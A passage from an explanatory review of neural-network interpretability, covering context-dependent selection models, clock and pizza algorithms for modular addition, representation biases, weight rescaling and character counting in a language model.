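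Both statements can be true, because the label depends partly on how one describes the network. The simplest case is a rank-one network, in which the connection from unit j to unit i is proportional to mᵢnⱼ, so two lists of numbers define all the connections. A pulse then moves the choice by an amount proportional to

Σᵢ nᵢgᵢIᵢ,

where Iᵢ is the current that the pulse delivers to unit i, and gᵢ is the unit's gain, meaning how much its firing changes when its current changes slightly. The cue works by changing the gains. If we describe the network by its firing rates, the pulse enters as gᵢIᵢ, which changes with the cue, while the selection vector nᵢ stays fixed. That counts as input modulation. If we describe the same network by its currents, the input Iᵢ is fixed and the selection vector is nᵢgᵢ, which counts as selection vector modulation. Pagan and colleagues use firing rates. They point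 out that Mante's original analysis used the other description, which could not have revealed input modulation in networks with inputs of that kind.

It also follows that "input modulation" need not happen outside prefrontal cortex. The gains that change can belong to the prefrontal neurons themselves.

Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, worked out what else the connections must contain for the selection vector to change when one describes the network by firing rates. Rank-one networks can do the task, but only by input modulation. To get selection vector modulation, a network needs at least one extra pattern that acts as a relay between the stimulus and the choice. If E₀ is the strength of the direct link from stimulus to choice, E₁ that of the link from stimulus to relay, and E₂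 that of the link from relay to choice, then the total effect of a pulse is

E₀ + E₁E₂.

The cue produces input modulation when it changes E₀ or E₁. Changing E₂ produces selection vector modulation, because the stimulus still reaches the relay at full strength and is stopped only afterwards. Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three network that uses only selection vector modulation. After regression, its plots were indistinguishable from those of the rank-one networks.

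This exposes a limit of the eight-node model, in which each node stands for an input or a choice and none for a relay. If prefrontal cortex let colour through to a relay and blocked it there, the model might still fit the data best with inhibition of the colour nodes. Its fit to 11% of the variance is not strong evidence against such a relay in the other 89%. One could test whether adding relay nodes improves the fit, but Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' results suggest that the fit might not settle whether there is a relay.

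Zhang and colleagues looked for a sign of the relay in activity alone. Relay activity should rise and then fall between the arrival of a pulse and the decision, so they measured how much of the response to a pulse lay in extra, short-lived patterns. Across 3,892 trained networks, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of selection vector modulation. But it worked because nearly all the activity in those networks served the task. Adding dimensions that contribute nothing to the computation made the measure unreliable, and prefrontal cortex probably has many such dimensions. Zhang and colleagues also built two networks that use different mechanisms but have identical activity, so no measure based on activity alone could distinguish them, however many neurons one recorded.

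A perturbation could test whether the cue changes only the inputs to prefrontal cortex or also changes the selection vector. An experimenter would impose the same pattern of firing there in both contexts, bypassing the normal sensory input, and measure how far it moves the monkey's choice. The imposed firing should have the same effect in both contexts if only the inputs change, and a larger effect in one context than in the other if the selection vector changes. The experimenter would have to match the firing that the stimulation produces, not just the current, because the cue may change the neurons' gains.

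## Modular addition: circles in small networks whose weights can be read

Researchers could not determine from prefrontal recordings which mechanism the monkeys used, partly because nobody can read the connections there. In a small artificial network, they can read every connection and change any of them. The best-studied example is a network that does clock arithmetic. Seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock, so 9 + 7 = 4 modulo 12. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by the modulus, which is 12 here.

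In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to add modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112. An attention layer mixes information from the two, with weights that can depend on the input. The result goes to 512 hidden units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers, and its answer is the one with the highest score.

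Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly, so it must have learned more than a lookup table of the training pairs.

### Finding the circles

The input represents each number only as a label, so it doesn't include the fact that 5 comes after 4. The network learns an embedding for each number, which is a list of 128 values. Together the embeddings form a table like the recordings in earlier sections, with one row for each number instead of each moment.

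Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, applied PCA to such tables from networks that add modulo 59. The first two components arranged the 59 numbers in a circle, and the next two arranged them in another. The numbers were not in their usual order. On one circle, 0 and 1 were 17 places apart. A circle with frequency k puts the number a at the angle

wa, where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus.

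Nanda and colleagues found their circles with a Fourier transform, which splits each column of the table into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong. The cosine and sine waves of one frequency give the two coordinates of points on a circle.

Circles alone would not be very informative, because PCA must return waves whenever the similarity of two embeddings depends only on the difference between the two numbers. It finds waves in smooth recordings for the same reason. The fact that only six frequencies were strong is more informative. But the later parts of the network made significant use of only five of them, so one clear circle in the embeddings contributed little to the answer.

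The number of circles also depends on the type of network. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use every available frequency, while those with learned embeddings or more layers use only a handful. The number of dimensions therefore differs greatly between networks that perform the same task.

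A Fourier transform can also hide a simple structure if the numbers are in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 by doing clock arithmetic on exponents. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of the same number, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 × 4 = 3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶ = 1. The transformer's embeddings at first seemed to contain a dense mixture of frequencies, and earlier findings of this kind had suggested that multiplication networks use a less interpretable method. When the numbers were sorted by exponent, the embeddings contained only a few frequencies.

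### How the network gets from angles to an answer

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network adds angles. For each of the five frequencies, the embeddings supply the cosine and sine of wa and wb. The attention layer and hidden units combine them according to two trigonometric identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

The output weights then score every candidate answer c:

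cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos w(a + b − c).

This score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others, but with a single frequency the margin can be tiny. At k = 14, a candidate that is 8 too high is off by 14 × 8 = 112 steps around a circle of 113, so it is one step from the correct answer and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from all five frequencies. If they have equal weight, the correct answer gets 5 and this candidate only 1.4.

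The circles support the first step of this account by showing that the embeddings represent numbers as angles, and at which frequencies. The attention weights, hidden units and scores were also periodic, but Nanda and colleagues call all of this evidence only suggestive because it does not show that the network adds the angles.

Evidence for the addition came from the weights that connect the hidden units to the scores. These weights consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Each pattern corresponds to one direction in the hidden units' activity. Nanda and colleagues measured the activity along each of these directions and found that cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b) explained 93% to 98% of its variance.

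They then used ablation, deleting part of the activity and measuring how the network's error changed. Deleting the activity along the ten directions raised the error from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than treating all 113 answers as equally likely. Deleting all the other activity instead halved the original error. The network therefore depends on the angle sums and performs slightly better without the rest.

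Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues track how it developed. The circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while the network was still failing on new pairs, so accuracy alone would not have shown it forming.

### Multiplying two points or averaging them

Zhong and colleagues compared transformers that had ordinary attention, like Nanda's, with transformers that had constant attention. Constant attention always gives both numbers the same weight, so the hidden units receive only the sum of the two embeddings. Both kinds of transformer learned the task, and the embeddings of both formed nearly perfect circles. Zhong and colleagues argued that they nevertheless used different procedures, which they called the clock (ordinary attention) and the pizza (constant attention).

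A 12-hour dial can show both. Each hour is 30°, so 9 lies at 270° and 7 at 210°, with coordinates (0, −1) and (−0.87, −0.5).

The clock multiplies coordinates, as in Nanda's identities. The new cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the new sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. The point (−0.5, 0.87) lies at 120°, which is 4 on the dial.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives (−0.43, −0.75). This midpoint lies inside the circle at 240°, half of 270° + 210°. Doubling the angle gives 480°, or 120° after a full turn, so the answer is again 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 60°, which also doubles to 120°. All pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The regions nearest each such line look like opposite slices of a pizza.

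A network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For a midpoint (x, y), the network could therefore compute

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.

For 9 and 7 these come to −0.32 and 0.61, a point at about 117°, and the nearest hour is still 4. The hidden units can easily compute absolute values, because one unit can output x when x is positive and another can output −x when x is negative.

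Trained networks use many more units. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that each unit in a pizza network responds most to midpoints in one direction, φ, and contributes to the output at the angle 2φ. The directions are spread fairly evenly, so adding up the units approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(θ − φ)] cos(2φ − γ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − γ).

Here θ is the direction of the midpoint, γ is the angle of a candidate answer, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The right-hand side is largest when γ = 2θ, so the units together double the angle, although no single unit does. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same doubling in networks without attention and shows that an even spread of directions cancels the errors of individual units.

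### Measurements that separated the two procedures

The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. On the 12-hour dial, 11 and 5 are opposite each other, and so are 10 and 4. Both midpoints are at the centre, although 11 + 5 = 4 and 10 + 4 = 2, so the network cannot tell the two sums apart. More generally, the pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre:

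|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

Zhong and colleagues based one measurement, distance irrelevance, on this extra factor. It is low when the score of the correct answer depends mainly on a − b, as in the pizza, and higher when it does not. Another measurement, gradient symmetry, compares the effects of small changes to the two embeddings. In a network that adds the embeddings first, the same change to either one has the same effect, so the symmetry is near 100%. The clock multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other, so the effects usually differ.

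They also removed all but the largest circles from the embeddings. The results for one network of each kind were:

| Measurement | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| How closely the embeddings form circles | about 99.8% | about 99.8% |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

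With one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. Accuracy in the clock network did not depend on a − b. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In the full network, the other circles compensate where one fails, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

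Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

### Are the clock and the pizza one algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers from 0 to 90 meet each condition, but only the number 10 meets both. They argue that the networks combine less exact conditions in a similar way. A unit is active when the answer falls in a set of numbers close together on its circle, and the output is the number consistent with the different circles. They found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention.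 They also proved that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores a network of links level by level. It is the same algorithm whether a program keeps its list of places to visit in a queue or a linked list. They accept that clocks and pizzas may differ in detail, but treat the difference as one of implementation.

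Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and dispute most of the difference in detail. They describe the input to a hidden unit as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′).

If φ and φ′ are equal in every unit, the inputs to all units of one frequency depend only on cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These sums are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc. If φ and φ′ are unrelated, the inputs form a torus in four dimensions. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs would instead form a circle.

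Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then applied PCA to a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's group had published. In each network, two components explained more than 99% of the variance in one group of units, and plotting the activity on those components gave nearly the same disc for both networks. The team found a torus in a different kind of network, which receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

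Here a compressed picture is useful for ruling out the clock as Zhong describes it. In that account attention does the multiplication, so the hidden units should receive a circle, but they receive a disc. The result is less of a problem for Nanda and colleagues, who attributed the identities to the attention layer and hidden units together. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports both patterns in both kinds of transformer, with pizza-like units in the first layer and clock-like products in later layers and the output.

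The disc does not prove that the two kinds of transformer are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each kind and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most. They then measured the distance between the resulting distributions, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was only 0.03 between ordinary and constant attention, and at least 0.17 between either of them and the side-by-side networks. But when they recalculated Zhong's gradient symmetry for every combination of inputs and answers, the distance between the two kinds of attention was 0.78, which they label a very strong difference. In the networks with ordinary attention, they also found a few units whose input already contained a term for the sum of the angles. Ordinary attention therefore seems to do some multiplying, but much less than the original clock account implied.

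Zhong's measurements are also imperfect, since neither gradient symmetry nor distance irrelevance always separates the two kinds of attention. Yip and colleagues explain why a pizza network's outputs can resemble a clock's. Pizza networks have additional circles at twice the main frequencies, which compensate for pairs of inputs that are nearly opposite. A network can therefore average its inputs and still produce scores that depend little on a − b.

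### When two mechanisms count as the same

Sun and Toneva (2026) argue in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that one can answer this only after choosing a level of detail. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test a measure of equivalence, they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They built 100 networks for each program and compared the networks' internal activity. Similarity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. All six programs do the same task, and a coarse description would treat the four sorting programs as one method, but a finer one separates them.

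Clocks and pizzas are likewise the same if both are described as "represent the numbers as angles on several circles, combine them, and choose the answer on which the circles agree". From this description, one can predict that deleting an important frequency will cause errors, but not what will happen when an experimenter changes the length of an embedding without changing its angle.

Suppose the experimenter doubles the length of the vector for 9 on the 12-hour dial, from (0, −1) to (0, −2). A pure clock would produce (−1, 1.73), which is twice as long but still at 120°, so the answer stays 4. In a pure pizza, the midpoint would move to (−0.43, −1.25), at 251°. Doubling that angle and subtracting 360° gives 142°, so the nearest hour is now 5.

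Changes like this matter for finding inputs that make a network fail. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* separates perturbations of the embeddings into changes in angle and length. It predicts that efficient attacks will target the frequencies the network uses to add, and its experiments confirm this.

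## Networks trained on two features: variance that does not track use

In one of the modular addition networks, a clear circle in the embeddings contributed little to the answer, which researchers learned only by examining the later layers. A more controlled way to compare variance with use is to train a network on two tasks that count equally, then measure how much of its activity each accounts for. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) did this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks small enough to train hundreds of times.

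### An easy feature and a hard one

Their basic network receives a list of zeros and ones and has two outputs. One output reports a single input, A. The other reports whether the sum of four different inputs is odd:

easy = A, hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2.

All the other inputs are noise. The main experiments supplied four copies of A to match the four inputs of the hard feature, but a single copy gave similar results. The two features are independent, each equals 1 half the time, and each determines one output. The network has four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. After training, both outputs were correct on all held-out examples.

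Lampinen and colleagues then examined the last hidden layer, which feeds directly into the outputs. They used regression to predict its 64 activations from each feature separately, and calculated how much of the total variance each explained. In a later essay, *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues report that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%.

For a feature that equals 1 half the time, the explained variance is (d/2)², where d is the distance between the average state for 0 and the average state for 1. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means the easy feature moves the state about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as far as the hard one. By pushing the activations along either feature's direction, the researchers could flip the network's answer for that feature on every example without changing its answers for the other. The hard feature needed a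 smaller push.

Part of the gap in variance between the two features came from the order in which the network learned them. It learned the easy feature almost at once, and even before training, a linear decoder could read that feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was improving on the hard feature. Training on the easy feature first hardly changed the final shares of variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had the larger share.

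The rest of the gap seems to come from the number of ways a network can compute the hard feature. To check whether exactly one of X and Y is 1, it can compute "X or Y" and rule out "X and Y", or it can compute "X without Y" and "Y without X" and check whether either is true. These methods use different intermediate signals, which a regression on the final answer largely misses. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of W, X, Y and Z. By this measure, the gap vanished when the network had learned the hard feature first but stayed large when it had learned both features together.

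Factors other than ease also affected how much variance a feature got. Features that were rare in the training data got less than common ones, and transformers generally gave more to features they had to report earlier in their output. In image classifiers, the direction of the bias depended on the architecture. Ordinary convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest feature, but residual networks, which have extra connections that skip layers, favoured shape. They did so even though they too learned colour first. Adding other objects to the images and reducing the number of possible answers shifted the residual networks back towards colour and texture. One therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that hard features always get a tenth of the variance.

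### What PCA and similarity comparisons would conclude

On a plot of the first two principal components, the basic network's states form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature has no visible effect. A researcher who had only this plot would correctly conclude that the network outputs A, but would miss the other half of what it does. The largest component affects the output here, unlike in the two-unit circuit.

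The hard feature appeared in the third component, and in the fourth or later ones as Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on more easy features. When they kept only the first two components of one network's activity, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. t-SNE plots, which keep neighbouring points close together, showed the hard feature more clearly with one easy feature, but it was difficult to see with four.

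Researchers also compare whole networks, or a network and a brain, by representational similarity analysis. For each system they measure the distance between the states that every pair of inputs produces, and they then correlate the two lists of distances. Suppose a network's squared distances are 10 units for a pair of inputs that differ in the easy feature, plus 1 unit for a pair that differ in the hard one. Over many pairs, the correlation with a network that computes only the easy feature is

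10/√(10² + 1²) ≈ 0.995,

and the correlation with a network that computes only the hard feature is 1/√101 ≈ 0.10. The comparison would suggest that the network does the easy task and almost nothing else.

The trained networks showed the same pattern. Some networks that computed only hard features were more similar to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs than to others trained on the same task. This matters when neuroscientists use the similarity between two animals as the ceiling for how well a model can match a brain. According to the 2025 essay, two animals might compute the same hard feature in ways that do not match, so a model could reach the ceiling without computing that feature.

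### Rescaling a hidden layer

These biases arose in training, but simple algebra shows that they could have been almost anything. Take a linear network with one hidden layer, h = W₁x, and output y = W₂h. Let G be any invertible matrix of the right size. Replace W₁ with GW₁, and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹. The output becomes

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

so it is unchanged for every possible input. But the hidden activity has changed from h to Gh, and its covariance matrix from C to GCGᵀ. If the activity varies in every hidden direction, one can choose any other covariance matrix D of that kind and reach it by setting G = D^(1/2)C^(−1/2), because

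GCGᵀ = D^(1/2)C^(−1/2) C C^(−1/2)D^(1/2) = D.

The principal components and their variances can therefore be whatever one likes.

For example, let a and b be independent inputs with variance 1, and let the network copy them to its two outputs. In the table, a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix.

| G | Hidden activity | Output weights | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0; 0, 1) | (a, b) | (1, 0; 0, 1) | Undefined, since all directions have equal variance |
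| (10, 0; 0, 1) | (10a, b) | (0.1, 0; 0, 1) | a, with 99% of the variance |
| (1, 0; 0, 10) | (a, 10b) | (1, 0; 0, 0.1) | b, with 99% |
| (2, 1; 1, 2) | (2a + b, a + 2b) | (2/3, −1/3; −1/3, 2/3) | a + b, with 90% |

In the last row, the first output is (2/3)(2a + b) − (1/3)(a + 2b) = a, as before. All four networks depend equally on a and b, yet from PCA we would describe the second as a network about a, the third as one about b, and the fourth as one about their sum.

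In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the complete set of two-layer linear networks that fit a given dataset as well as possible, provided the hidden layer is not too narrow. Rescaling by G produces some of these networks. The hidden layer can also carry signals that the task does not need, as long as the output weights cancel them. In one demonstration, they chose weights that arranged the hidden states of a set of items into the outline of an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy.

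Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, do not allow every G. One can still multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add units that connect to nothing. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until its hidden responses to 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer for any training image.

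They also let linear networks drift at random through the set of best solutions. A decoder trained on the initial hidden activity soon failed, although the networks' outputs on the training data had not changed. Neuroscientists have observed similar drift in animals whose behaviour stays stable. Such drift is compatible with an unchanged computation, but the algebra does not prove that the computation stays the same in the animals.

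### Computing on encrypted data

After rescaling, a linear decoder can still recover a and b. The 2025 essay gives a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this can work. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, choose a random whole number q and a small random number r, and use a secret odd number p:

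c = pq + 2r + m.

Anyone who knows p can decrypt c by dividing it by p and checking whether the remainder is odd (m = 1) or even (m = 0). With p = 101, 1 might be encrypted once as 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714 and once as 9 × 101 + 4 + 1 = 914. The sum of these two numbers, 1,628, leaves a remainder of 12. This is even, so the sum decrypts to 0, which is the correct value of 1 + 1 modulo 2. Their product, 652,596, leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1.

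Adding four encrypted bits in this way would give the hard feature of Lampinen's network in encrypted form. Adding and multiplying bits is enough to build any logical circuit, but the remainders must stay below p, and practical schemes need much larger numbers and extra steps to ensure this. Someone who recorded every number in such a computation but did not know p would have no simple way to decode the bits, and PCA would not help.

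Homomorphic encryption shows that a system can compute systematically without any readable representation of the variables it uses. Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that brains or trained networks encrypt their signals. They note that the method is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar computational demands may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

### Simplified transformers on new data

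One can check whether a compressed description has left out anything important by removing the low-variance signals and seeing whether errors follow. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found that the result can depend on the inputs.

The experiment used small transformers trained to predict each closing bracket in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To do this, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Each network had two layers with one attention head per layer. An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current position, the query, with a list for each earlier position, the key, and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. The queries and keys had 32 dimensions.

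Friedman and colleagues collected the second layer's keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and found their leading directions by singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. They then ran the network with the keys and queries projected onto a few of these directions. With four of the 32 dimensions, this simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On new patterns the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. On sequences nested more deeply than in training, the original got about 75% of its predictions right. A version with eight dimensions failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded.

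The errors show that the simplification had lost precise information about depth. The leading directions distinguished odd depths from even ones and gave a rough estimate of depth, so when the simplified head erred, it tended to attend an even number of positions away from the correct bracket. This information was usually enough for familiar patterns.

A larger network, trained to predict the next character of Java programs, gave similar but less uniform results. It had four layers with four heads each, and 64 dimensions per head. The researchers cut one head at a time to 16 dimensions and counted how often the network's prediction stayed the same, using only cases where the original was right. The biggest effect came from reducing a head that seems to help copy words from earlier in the program. With that head reduced, predictions on repeated words stayed the same 75% of the time in Java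 and 61% of the time in programming languages the network was not trained on.

No clear gap appeared for Java programs nested more deeply than those in training, or in one of two tests on translating instructions into commands. Another simplification, which made the bracket network attend only to the best match, did slightly better than the original on deep nesting. A simplified network can therefore make the original look better or worse than it is. The leading directions came only from familiar data, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that including new data might have reduced some of the gaps.

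Hawes and Nolan similarly found that their simulated agent needed more components at unfamiliar speeds. Clamping its third component seemed to matter only when the speeds differed from those in training. They also found that a unit's weight in the principal components was a poor guide to its influence. They could shift the agent's stopping place with fewer than 2% of the units when they selected units for their effect on behaviour, but needed larger groups when they selected them by weight in the components.

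### Whether noise, regularisation or limited capacity restores the link

A reasonable reply is that real networks are not free to use just any G. Neurons are noisy, training usually penalises large weights, and every circuit has limited room for useless signals. These pressures might give important signals more variance. Braun and colleagues tested parts of this reply mathematically and found that the result depends on the kind of noise.

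Noise in the inputs does not fix the representation. In a linear network with input noise of variance σ², the expected error rises by

(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This depends only on the product W₂W₁, which G leaves alone. Performance on new data does not fix the representation either, for the same reason.

Noise in the weights does. In the two-input example, if every weight receives independent noise of variance σ², the expected squared error is, apart from a constant,

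2σ²(H + R),

where H is the total variance of the hidden activity and R is the sum of the squared output weights. H + R is 4 for the first network in the table, about 102 for the second and third, and about 11 for the fourth. The minimum is 4, and only rotations and reflections of the first network reach it. Braun and colleagues proved the general version: the linear networks that best withstand weight noise all have the same similarities between hidden states, and the training data determine these similarities. Signals that the task doesn't need disappear from the hidden layer. Minimising the sum of all squared weights also fixes the similarities, though not always to the same values.

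Even then, variance depends on an output's size, not its importance. Suppose the first output had to be sa instead of a. If the hidden activity is ga, the output weight must be s/g, and the penalty g² + s²/g² is lowest when g² = s. With s = 10, the hidden-layer variance due to a would be ten times that due to b, even if both outputs were equally important downstream.

Noise in training may have a similar effect. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of data. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) approximate the effect of this randomness as a penalty on large gradients. They prove that in an idealised deep linear network the penalty selects a single representation, up to rotation and overall scale, although almost all the networks with the lowest error lack it. The proof requires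 the network's remaining errors to be independent of the input, and they say it suggests at least six ways the result can fail. The result also concerns agreement between networks, which could all share the same bias. Lampinen and colleagues suggest in the 2025 essay that different systems may look alike mainly because they all represent the easiest features strongly.

Experiments on trained nonlinear networks only partly support the reply. The 2025 essay reports that the biases generally persist under weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which silences random units during training. But when Lampinen and colleagues combined moderate dropout with Adam, a common training algorithm, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one in the fully trained networks. With plain gradient descent the easy feature still accounted for more, and in transformers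 dropout made little difference. Noise can therefore change the shares of variance substantially, but it did not reliably equalise them for two features that the network used equally.

The argument from limited capacity is the weakest part of the reply. The width of the layers had little effect on the gap between the features. The two-input example also has no spare capacity, since two outputs that vary independently need at least two hidden units, yet G can give either signal 99% of the variance. A shortage of units can force out unused signals, but it does not determine the relative sizes of the signals the network uses.

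In recurrent networks, the size of the output weights seems to matter more. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) reports that, among networks trained on neuroscience tasks, those with small output weights produced their output from the largest principal components, while those with large output weights produced it from directions at right angles to those components. The networks with large weights also developed a feedback loop that protected the output from noise without giving it much variance. Researchers can check an artificial network's output weights to see which case applies, but they can't check those of a recorded brain area.

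## Line breaks, weekdays and grids: shapes found in language models

Researchers can read and change the weights of a large language model, as they can in a small network, so they can check whether a shape in its activations takes part in a computation. They have checked a curve that tracks the length of a line of text, circles of weekdays and months, and a grid that forms while a model reads its prompt, and the results differ considerably.

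A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. The population state is this list at a chosen layer.

### Counting characters in a line

Many documents have a fixed line width, with a line break wherever the next word would not fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. The task is made harder because the model receives tokens as code numbers that do not indicate how many characters each one has. One of their prompts has lines of up to 50 characters and stops 42 characters into a line, where the next word should be "aluminum". With a space before it and a full stop after it, the word takes up ten characters and would not fit, so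 the model correctly predicts a line break.

To see how the model represents the character count, Gurnee and colleagues wrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the population states after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components accounted for 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages formed a twisting curve much like a helix. The curve itself is one-dimensional, with the count varying along it, but it spans about six dimensions.

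A linear decoder also predicted the count, with an R² of 0.985. Someone who had used only the decoder might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

The ripples in the curve are not very informative, because PCA can produce them for the same reason it finds phantom oscillations in smooth recordings. Gurnee and colleagues got similar ripples from a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, in which each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest. Any model that packs many ordered values into a few dimensions would probably show them.

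### How attention heads find the end of the line

The model has to compare the current count with the line width. It stores the width at the line-break tokens of earlier lines, along a curve similar to the one for the count. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call "boundary heads", whose query and key weights rotate one curve relative to the other. Before this rotation, each count is most similar to the equal width, but their cosine similarity is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count is most similar to a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity close to 1.

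A circle is enough to show why this works. Put the count i at the angle ωi and the width k at the angle ωk, and let the head turn every count by ωε. The match between them is then

cos ω(i + ε − k),

which is largest when k − i = ε, that is, when exactly ε characters remain. The head therefore attends to the earlier line break when the end of the line is near, and the same turn works for every width. If the model stored both numbers along straight lines, the match would be proportional to i × k. That product keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the end of the line.

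A single peak is ambiguous because the match is equally good a little before and after it. For example, one of Haiku's boundary heads gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Other heads in the same layer turn the curve by different amounts, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter.

The last step is to compare the remaining space r with the length l of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions. The word fits if r − l is at least zero, so a flat boundary separates cases that need a line break from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues built such a boundary from average states and tested it on real text. It correctly ranked pairs of positions, one with a line break and one without, 91% of the time.

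### Interventions, and what each method contributed

Gurnee and colleagues deleted the leading count components from one early layer. The model's predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. They then changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt by replacing each state a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ₄₂ is the average state for a count of 42 and μ_c the average for some other count c. (They adjusted the token before it to match.) Changing only the six components was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

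The researchers also used their account of the heads to disrupt the model's line-break predictions. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to a pair of at-signs (@@), which marks positions in listings of changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted this pair into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the break properly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

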